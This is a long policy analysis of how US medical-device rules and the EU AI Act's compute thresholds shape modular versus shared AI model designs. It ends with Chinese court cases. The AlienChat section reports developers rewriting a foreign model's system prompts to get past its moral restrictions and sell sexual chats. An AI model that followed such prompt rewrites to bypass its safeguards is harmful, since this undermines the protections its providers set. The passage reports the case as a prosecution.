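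The manufacturer has to work out whether each of the product's other functions affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review, and whether that effect could be negative. The FDA suggests checking whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation, shares necessary code, writes to the same memory, slows the processor or uses the same screen. The manufacturer must record its conclusion even if it finds no effect, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the record. The submission only has to cover possible negative effects and any benefits the manufacturer wants to mention on the label.

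The FDA recommends separating the functions as far as possible in their code, data and architecture, because this makes the function under review easier to assess on its own. A manufacturer that cannot separate them must explain how they depend on each other and must control the resulting risks. In one of the FDA's examples, an app checks phone photos for skin cancer. The FDA does not review the phone or its camera, but the developer has to test whether the camera's pictures are good enough.

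### A hospital product built twice

A hospital product might book scanner appointments, move brain scans with a suspected stroke to the top of the radiologist's list, and draft reports from the radiologist's dictated findings. In a modular version, an ordinary scheduling program makes the bookings, an image model triages the scans, and a small text-only language model drafts the reports.

| Function | United States | EU |
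|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Not a device | Not a device |
| Image triage | FDA review before sale | Probably class IIb |
| Drafting from the radiologist's findings | No review, under the FDA's enforcement policy | Probably not a device if it only formats the findings; at least class IIa if it suggests a diagnosis |
| Drafting from the scan itself | FDA review before sale | Up to class III |

If the developer builds all three functions on one general model, the table stays the same, because both regimes classify software by its purpose. Booking an appointment is still not a medical function, even though the booking tool uses the same parameters as the triage tool. But the developer will find it harder to prove that the functions are separate.

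The difference is greatest when the developer updates the product. Suppose the developer wants the reports to sound less stiff. In the modular version, it replaces the language model, and a file comparison proves that the image model has not changed. In the shared version, retraining changes parameters that triage also uses, so the developer has to test triage again, and a test can give only statistical evidence. If the old version found 136 of 140 strokes in the test scans and the new one finds 133, triage may have become worse, or the difference may be chance.

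The FDA expects this kind of assessment whenever a manufacturer modifies an "other function". If the change could significantly harm the reviewed function, the manufacturer may need to file a new submission, even though it only meant to improve the writing.

A shared model also makes it harder to control what data each function receives. The modular report drafter cannot analyse a scan because it never receives one. A general model that has just triaged a scan may still have it in context when it drafts the report, and the draft might include something the radiologist never mentioned. To prevent this, the developer could start a new session for each function and pass only text to the drafting session. The developer would then have to show that the software always does this.

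MDCG 2019-11 has no example of two modules that share a neural network. The manufacturer would probably have to place the model inside the medical module and treat the booking tool as an outside program that uses it.

With this extra work included, the cost formula from the school platform becomes F + rc + (k − r)s, where F + rc is the cost of the regulated unit and s is the cost of evidence that each of the k − r other functions does no harm. With the same illustrative values as before, the hospital product costs €40,000 plus 2s. If s is €1,000 for separate modules and €8,000 for a shared model, the totals are €42,000 and €56,000. The gap grows over time because the developer of the shared version has to repeat much of the testing with each update.

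The developer could avoid most of these repeated tests by freezing one copy of the general model for triage and updating another copy for bookings and reports. It would then have to maintain two models.

Consultants advise manufacturers to separate the modules of their software. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) recommends splitting modular products "deliberately", and the consultancy Innolitics, in its introduction to the FDA policy, says a clean split helps reduce regulatory overhead. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, goes further: "The days of monolithic software architectures are behind us." In support, she quotes a sentence that requires each module to "independently meet regulatory standards", a demanding condition that does not forbid two modules from sharing a model. Such advice is good evidence of what the rules reward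 but weaker evidence of what manufacturers have done, especially as it comes from firms that sell compliance help.

### Keeping image analysis apart from advice

An exemption for software that advises health professionals gives US developers another reason to split their products. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current text dates from 29 January, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

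- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

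The first criterion excludes any model that analyzes scans. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, and a device's results generally do too if the software uses them as the device's label allows. A developer could therefore build a chain of two models. The first, a reviewed device, measures a nodule on a lung scan. The second combines that measurement with the patient's age and smoking history and lists options for follow-up. If the second model meets the other criteria, it needs no review. A single model that produced the list directly from the scan would be a device, even if it gave the doctor the same advice.

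This chain would not work with an image tool whose label says that its output is only for deciding which scan to read first. A second model could not use that output to recommend treatment and still rely on the exemption.

The fourth criterion may favour specialised models too. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the software, including the data used, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. A company that trained a small model on hospital records can write this description more easily than one that uses another company's general model and knows little about its training data. The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a doctor would not have time to check its reasoning.

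Software that gives one specific answer instead of several options normally fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that drafts a report from a radiologist's findings and includes a specific diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to review. The hospital product's drafting function relies on this policy, which would no longer cover the function if it also analysed the scan.

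The exemption has been more controversial than the FDA's separate treatment of functions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions that the statute did not support and argued that this held back new products. A narrower exemption also reduces the benefit of splitting off an advice module, since the module would more often need review anyway.

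### Planning updates in advance

A manufacturer that expects to frequently update a device can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

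Such a plan is easier to write for a narrow module. The maker of a stroke triage model might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A developer that wants to adopt its supplier's next general model can't say in advance what will change. It could still promise to test every medical function before each release, but the FDA would have to accept those tests as sufficient for a model that does not yet exist.

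A plan can therefore remove some of the disadvantage of a shared model, but only for changes the developer can foresee. The plan covers the medical functions. The manufacturer can already change the non-medical functions without the FDA's permission, as long as the changes do not significantly affect the functions the agency reviewed.

### One foundation model and several clearances

The Israeli company Aidoc has built several medical devices on CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine), its foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. In January, the FDA (2026) cleared a device that uses CARE to look for eleven conditions in CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. The device alerts doctors to suspected cases so that they open those scans sooner. It does not make a diagnosis, and its preview images carry a caption restricting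 their use to prioritisation.

Under the usual US procedure, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Aidoc compared its new device with its existing tool for a single condition, aortic dissection, which is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Both contain modules that Aidoc fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, one whose parameters no longer change. The FDA accepted the comparison, although the new device covers eleven conditions instead of one.

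In a letter stamped 26 March 2026, the FDA separately cleared an Aidoc device for four more conditions: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder. Aidoc compared this device with the same aortic dissection tool, so the three clearances cover lists of one, eleven and four conditions rather than the foundation model itself.

Aidoc tested the four-condition device on 280 cases for each condition, and three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. Four separate sets would have required 1,120 scans, but Aidoc needed only 772, almost a third fewer, because some scans served for more than one condition. Aidoc could have made the same reduction with four unrelated models, because it came from combining the tests.

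For the eleven-condition device, Aidoc reports an average sensitivity of 97 percent and an average specificity of 98 percent. Specificity is how often the software correctly leaves a scan unflagged when a condition is absent. If errors on different conditions were independent, a scan with none of the eleven would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one false alert. The real rate is probably lower, because the same confusing scan may cause several errors. Aidoc says that its device produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products. A hospital would need the combined rate to judge how much extra work the alerts create, and it cannot get that rate from the single-condition average alone.

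Aidoc gives technical and commercial reasons for using a shared model. In an announcement about an earlier version, it said the foundation model lets it develop and refine products faster than it could with models built for a single use. It sells software for the eleven conditions in one workflow with software for three others that the FDA had already cleared. A radiologist can therefore use what looks like one product, although the FDA has several devices on file. Nothing in these documents suggests that the rules led Aidoc to choose a shared model, but the rules did not prevent it from using one.

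Locking the foundation model fits the rules well, whatever Aidoc's reasons for doing so. The company can add a module for new conditions without changing the modules the FDA has already cleared. Replacing the foundation model under an existing device would be harder. The public database entry *K252970 BriefCase-Triage* lists no authorised change control plan for the eleven-condition device, so Aidoc would need a new submission if a new foundation model could significantly affect the detection of any of the eleven conditions. The FDA took 112 days to decide on the last submission. With a review of that length, a company that improved its model every month would have three newer versions before it could release the first.

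Aidoc's case is easier than the hospital product's because all the conditions its software is cleared for involve the same kind of triage. But the company is also developing automatic draft reports. If the software generates these from the scan, the drafting function will need FDA review as well. Aidoc could avoid that review by giving the function only what the radiologist has written, but then the radiologist would still have to find everything on the scan first.

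## General-purpose models in the EU and the one-third rule

Medical device law affects a foundation model only through the devices that contain it. The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, and their providers have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. But the Act does not specify how general a model must be to count as general-purpose, or how much a second company must change a model to become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle both points mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

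### The test for a general-purpose model

The Commission measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A recital of the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes 10²³ FLOP. Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on how much data it was trained on. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and left it below the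 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and put it above the threshold.

In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission later raised it to 10²³ because several of the models used to set the lower figure came from academic groups and research non-profits and seemed unrepresentative. Even so, shortly before the duties took effect, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

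The test is only indicative. A model on either side of 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and exempt if it cannot. In one of the Commission's examples, a speech transcription model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and generates text, but is exempt because transcription is all it does well. Models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, play chess, forecast the weather or compose songs are exempt for the same reason.

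This exemption depends on what the model can do, whereas the classification of a hiring tool depends largely on what the provider sells it for. A provider therefore could not exempt a general chatbot model by marketing it as a transcription service. It is less clear whether the exemption covers coding models. In the consultation, the Commission said a model trained only on computer code might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. It dropped that example from the final guidelines and added that "text" includes code.

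### The duties at each tier

| Model | Duties of the provider |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build the model into their systems; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
| General-purpose, free and open-source | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
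| General-purpose with systemic risk, open-source or not | All the duties in the first row; notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks |

Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, for example to public health or security, that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Since companies allocate computing capacity in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

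A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards remove the risk. Its duties continue unless the Commission accepts its argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a developer that trains just under the threshold may still have the full set of duties.

Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of systemic-risk models send a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The framework sets out how the company manages risk in general, and the report applies this to a particular model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation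 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must name who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A company can use one copyright policy and some of the same governance measures for all its models, but it has to write technical documentation, publish a training summary and assess systemic risks for each one. This gives developers some reason to prefer a monolithic design, because a company that trains four general-purpose models does these three tasks four times, while one that trains a single model and adapts it to four products does them once.

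### Which computation counts

For the 10²³ test, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ test, it counts nearly everything that contributes to the model's capabilities:

- The original training and any fine-tuning, meaning further training on more specific data.
- The generation of synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100.
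- The training of any existing models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as a starting point.

The provider can leave safety tests, experiments that only informed its researchers, and the training of models that score the main model's answers out of its estimate of training compute. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30 percent.

The rule on merging creates a small incentive for modular designs. Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. If it merges their parameters, the compute totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the Act presumes systemic risk. If it keeps them separate and uses a router to send each request to one of them, the Commission's counting rules don't require adding the two amounts (whether the law should treat them as one model or two is a separate question). The incentive only matters to developers slightly above the threshold,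 and the Commission could still designate either model for its capabilities.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger parent model, offers another route. The parent's training does not count towards the small model's total, although the computation that the parent uses to generate private training data does. A company could therefore spend 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a parent model and 5 × 10²⁴ on a distilled one that keeps much of its ability but, taken alone, is below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines do not settle whether the two count as one model. The Commission might say they do, because it reads the word "model" broadly and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. But it also considers that a model's life begins with a large initial training run, and a distilled model may have had its own.

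### The original developer and everyone else

Once a provider has carried out that initial run, the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider can fine-tune the model, add abilities and release new versions without the result counting as a new model, but it must keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess the risks.

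Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

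A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well into the systemic-risk tier. If its developer spends another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on it, it is still the same model. For an outside company that modifies it, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no duties as a model provider, but one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and meet the other requirements in the last row of the table, though its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification.

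If the original developer keeps the model's training compute secret and nobody can estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model then becomes a provider, even though it would not have become one if it had known the true figure. A developer that discloses less about its model can therefore make it less attractive to companies planning large modifications, whether or not it intends to.

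The Commission's April consultation treated original developers and outside companies that modify their models more equally than the final rule does. It proposed a one-third test for both and measured the third against the legal thresholds, so the limit would have been about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for every model with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the final rule for outsiders by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. That is a fair reason to treat the two differently, because an original developer that trains its model further already has safety duties and is responsible for the result. If an outsider did the same work without such duties, possibly nobody would be responsible for the result.

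### Three modifiers who each use a quarter

Suppose three unrelated companies modify the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model one after another. Each starts from the previous version and uses a quarter of the original compute, or 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Company | Total added so far | Original compute known | Original compute unknown | If additions counted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider | Provider | Not a provider |
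| B | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Not a provider | Provider | Provider |
| C | 2.25 × 10²⁵ | Not a provider | Provider | Provider |

The guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification", so each company appears to count only its own work. If all three know how much compute was used to train the original model, none reaches the one-third threshold. Together they have added 75 percent of the original compute, more than twice the amount that would make a single company a provider.

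The guidelines do not define the "original model" for companies B and C. It could be the first model in the chain or the version each company received. The choice makes no difference in this example, because a received version has more compute behind it than the first model and therefore a higher limit. In a longer chain, the second reading would be very permissive. If each company added a quarter of the compute used before it, the total would reach about 3.8 times the original after six steps (1.25⁶), and none of the companies would become a new provider.

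The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the assessment is case by case. But company C could reply that its own quarter changed little and that it isn't responsible for what A and B did. If one customer had hired all three as contractors, that defence would probably fail, because the Act counts a company that has a model developed for it as the provider.

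The consultation included an aggregation rule for smaller models. If the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties, provided it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The Commission left this rule out of the final section on modifiers. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, but it is not a provider because it added only 22 percent of the original compute. If it adds 4 × 10²⁴, it passes the one-third mark and becomes a provider. The counting rule for reused parameters then seems to apply, and the total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ would put the model in the systemic-risk tier.

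### Building on someone else's model

The one-third rule gives a company a reason to modify an existing model instead of training its own. Suppose a legal publisher has 8 × 10²³ FLOP of compute available for a model that can answer all kinds of questions. If it trains one from scratch, it becomes a provider. If it instead fine-tunes a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it uses 27 percent as much compute as the original training, which is less than one-third, so it has no duties for the model.

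The publisher would probably choose fine-tuning even without the rule, because it benefits from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training that another company paid for. A rise in the number of fine-tuned models would therefore be poor evidence that the rule works as an incentive. The rule's effect would be clearest among companies close to the limit. In 2025 the Commission believed that few modifications were large enough to reach that limit, but it expected more in future.

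Companies close to the limit also have a reason to pick a larger base model. The same 8 × 10²³ FLOP would be 40 percent of the compute behind a model that took 2 × 10²⁴, which is over the one-third limit. The Commission defends the rule by arguing that a larger model also needs more computation for the same modification. If a company trains all P parameters, P cancels out of the formula, so the company reaches the limit when it uses a third as many tokens as the original developer, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is 12 trillion. The argument works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, because the computation depends on more than the amount of text.

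A cluster of modifications just below a third would be the clearest sign of this. But a company that stays below the limit does not have to document its modification, so outsiders would struggle to find such a cluster, and no one seems to have found one yet.

### Keeping the work with the original developer

A customer that wants a very large modification could pay the original developer to make it. The modification then counts as part of the existing model's lifecycle, and the customer does not become a model provider. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the parameters may help determine who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online interface. This gives developers a reason to sell fine-tuning as a service instead of handing over the parameters.

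But the developer would have to assess the modified version, and might charge for that work or refuse to do it. Most customers have no reason to ask, since their modifications are far below the one-third threshold. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to share their parameters, so growth in such services would not show that the rule caused it.

A transitional rule temporarily increases the advantage. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this extension covers the models' whole lifecycle. A diagram in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) contrasts such a model with a version modified using more than a third of the original's training compute. A developer that released a model in the EU in June 2025 and doubles its training compute in 2026 keeps the later deadline, but if an outside company adds 40 percent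 and releases the result, its duties begin immediately.

This gives established developers a reason to extend an old model instead of starting a new one. If they suddenly went back to training models from scratch after August 2027, that would suggest the deadline had discouraged them from doing so earlier, but new chips or better training data could also explain the change.

### Preferring narrow models

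The exemption for narrow models favours a modular design, at least for companies that train their own models. If the publisher of the school platform trains a speech model for transcription and a small model for marking essays, it probably has no general-purpose model and none of the duties that come with one. If it trains one large model for all ten functions, it has those duties in addition to its duties for high-risk systems. A publisher that licenses a general-purpose model doesn't face this choice, because the supplier has the model duties.

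For most companies, avoiding the rules for general-purpose models saves too little to decide the design. Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary cost money, but a company that can afford more than 10²³ FLOP of training will care more about whether customers want one assistant or several tools. Speech and weather models were also narrow long before the Act, for technical reasons.

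The exemption spares developers much more above 10²⁵ FLOP, where it also affects safety, because only a general-purpose model can belong to the systemic-risk tier. A model that could only design proteins would presumably be outside that tier, however much computation its training used and however dangerous some of the proteins were.

### Certainty for small firms, and its price

The Commission chose compute because providers can estimate it easily. A start-up can multiply its model's parameters by the number of training tokens, while a broad set of capability tests takes money and expertise. In the consultation, the Commission called existing benchmarks too immature for reliable criteria. It also wanted to spare small developers. In its answers to common questions, it explains that the high threshold keeps most fine-tuning free of provider duties, so that developers can build on existing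 models without an excessive burden.

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It is a worse proxy when a model is modified. Storing a model's parameters with less precision may change its answers but requires no training. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and change the model with much less computation than full retraining. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute, yet may affect safety more than extensive training on Portuguese law. The guidelines base the one-third figure on an "expectation" that the model will have changed significantly and cite no experiment.

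The rule is not technologically neutral either. If a model's original developer and an outside company each gave it the same 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, they could get identical results, but only the outside company would have created a new model. Meyers and colleagues accept accountability as a reason for such differences, and it does justify treating the outside company as a provider. It less clearly justifies the result for the chain of three companies, where much the same amount of training makes nobody responsible.

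### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

An alternative is to compare what the model does before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

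One recommendation is to give each model a capability profile, a list of scores for broad abilities. The method comes from *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which scores four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptual learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. After a model was modified, a regulator would add up how much each score had changed, counting a decrease the same as an increase. If the total exceeded a set limit, the modified model would count as new.

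Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it works better when a model is changed several times in succession. Suppose the limit is 1.2 points. Company A raises the reasoning score by 0.5, B then raises comprehension by 0.5, and C raises attention by 0.5. The sum of the differences between the first model and C's version is 1.5, so C's version counts as new, but the largest single difference is still 0.5. The regulator has to measure from the first model because each company's change is below the limit. The sum can miss changes that cancel out, such as when B undoes what A did.

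Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered comparing the models' answers to individual test questions. This picks up narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The capability profile, by contrast, could miss a large improvement at one dangerous task. It also measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so a model that had only stopped refusing requests might have almost the same profile as before. The researchers suggest adding such tendencies to the profile but leave that for future work.

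A behavioural test would remove the asymmetry between developers, because its result would not depend on who trained the model. One of the study's main examples is a provider that develops a new version of its own model, which might then require new documentation if the update were large. The test would also cost small firms more, which is the problem the Commission wanted to avoid. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments to find out how well cheaper measures, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour for each common method of modification. If compute predicted them well, the Commission could keep a compute threshold and would have evidence for where to set it. They do not propose a limit, because they regard setting one as a policy decision.

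### Proposals for revision in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines by early December 2026. (Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, apparently an error for 2025.) The AI Office has meanwhile begun enforcement, sending its first requests for information to providers in August.

The 10²⁵ threshold is under more pressure than the one-third rule. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would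 probably pass the threshold in the following months.

Raising the threshold would also affect modifiers in a way the Commission may not want. If it rose to 10²⁶ FLOP, the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally leave the systemic-risk tier. A modifier that did not know the model's training compute would then have to use the substitute for ordinary models, which would lower the modifier's limit from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The modifier's duties would be lighter, but they would apply after a modification that used a hundredth as much compute.

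## Where a model ends and a system begins

The one-third rule measures how much a company has modified a model, but the AI Act does not define "AI model". Its definition of a general-purpose model begins with "an AI model" and then describes what makes one general. A company that adds a filter, a database or a long list of instructions to another company's model therefore cannot look up in the Act whether it has changed the model or only the system around it. This distinction can determine which company has to deal with a risk.

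Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this article treat inference as the main feature that separates AI systems from ordinary software. A recital of the Act adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Neither the Act nor the guidelines explain which parts of a finished product still belong to the model.

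*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) argues that the Act's definition establishes what regulators have authority over but gives them little practical guidance on what to regulate. It proposes dividing every AI product into a decision model, data and an interface, because these three remain while the technology changes. This division helps regulators list what can go wrong, but it is less helpful for assigning duties, because a complaint about data may concern what a developer used in training or what the finished product looks up later, and different companies may control the two.

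### Definitions descended from the OECD's

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched existing definitions for a usable boundary between models and systems. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 laws, standards and other official or technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

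Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The OECD adapted its scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The international standards body ISO, the US standards agency NIST and the EU all drew on the OECD's work. The OECD in turn had the EU's draft AI Act in mind when it revised its definition of a system.

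The OECD has changed what it means by "model" since 2019, when the term referred to a representation of the world outside the system. In a self-driving car, the model might predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, while a separate part, the "operational logic", would turn the sensor readings into a decision to brake. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". By 2024 the term also covered networks that go straight from input to action without representing the world. Sun and colleagues count five different descriptions of a model in the OECD's 2024 memorandum. The OECD had deliberately left liability aside, so this vagueness did little harm until legislators used similar terms to divide duties between companies.

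*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, applies the OECD's description of a system to a model. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy". The rest of the definition closely follows the OECD's wording for a system, including the "explicit or implicit objectives" and the influence on "physical or virtual environments".

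Read alone, this definition would cover a whole chatbot, including its filters and interface. But the law also describes deployment as making a model available for purposes that include "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model. The loose definition probably brings few extra companies under the law, because the law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The definition could matter more after a release, when a developer has to decide whether a new tool or filter counts as a substantial modification of its "model".

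### Sorting the parts of a chatbot

Sun and colleagues propose a much narrower definition, in which a model consists only of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The interface and the configuration belong to the system. A component of the system counts as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. Architecture is the exception, included because the parameters cannot compute anything without it.

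| Part | Belongs to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the main parameters) | Model | Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed after release |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Model | It is a small set of trained parameters that works only when attached to the main ones |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | System | It is text that the model receives as input |
| Retrieval database | System | It holds documents for the model to consult, not trained parameters |
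| Output filter with fixed rules | System | It has no trained parameters |
| Output filter that is a trained classifier | Disputed | It has trained parameters, but they do a separate job |

The last row is weak because Sun and colleagues allow in their own table that a trained filter may be part of the model, yet treat output filters as system components when they discuss EU law. Another of their rules could resolve this. Several trained parts form one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot perform it alone. A classifier that checks finished answers for bomb-making instructions can check answers from any source, so it makes more sense to call it a second model within the same system.

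The same rule makes a mixture-of-experts network a single model, even though it contains many trained sub-networks and a routing mechanism that activates a few of them for each piece of text. The rule also helps decide whether two models behind a router count as one for the systemic-risk threshold. They are two models if each can answer requests alone, but if the developer trained them so that neither works without the other, they are one model and their training compute is added together. A developer close to the threshold would therefore have a reason to keep its models usable separately, even if a more tightly connected design performed better.

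Sun and colleagues do not decide whether an agent's tools, or the data that a chatbot retrieves, are part of the system or outside it. They also do not say how large a change must be to create a new model.

The distinction between model and system determines where a complaint about data belongs. Training data shapes the model's parameters, so a complaint about it concerns the model. A complaint about data that the product looks up while running concerns the system. A hospital letter naming a patient could therefore raise a model problem at a company that trained on it and a system problem at a company that keeps it in a database for its product to search. The second company can delete the letter in a minute, but the first may have to retrain its model to be sure that no trace is left.

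### The AlienChat prosecution

AlienChat was a Chinese app in which paying members chatted with AI companions. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a report in the Yangtze Evening News (扬子晚报), summarises the trial court's findings. In 2023 the developers connected the app to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompts to get past the model's moral restrictions. They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. About 24,000 users paid more than 3.6 million yuan. The police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one such chat.

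The defendants argued that any large language model can produce sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the developers had added, including the system prompts, the safety settings and the design of the app. In September 2025 it convicted two of the developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

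In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, a higher court in Shanghai kept the sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. 刘 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the authorities had disagreed about these two verbs from the beginning. The police had detained one defendant on suspicion of producing obscene material, but the prosecutors charged him with disseminating it.

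Whether a company "produces" or only "disseminates" text is closely related to the question of where the model ends. A company that produces text is its source, while one that only disseminates it passes on what something else has written. The higher court convicted the defendants of both and so rejected the argument that the model alone was the source, but the two newspapers do not report its reasons.

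A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave fuller reasons in a similar case. The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes six people who ran a service for sexual chats and pictures. They too had rewritten an existing model's system prompts and pointed out that the users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that the users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

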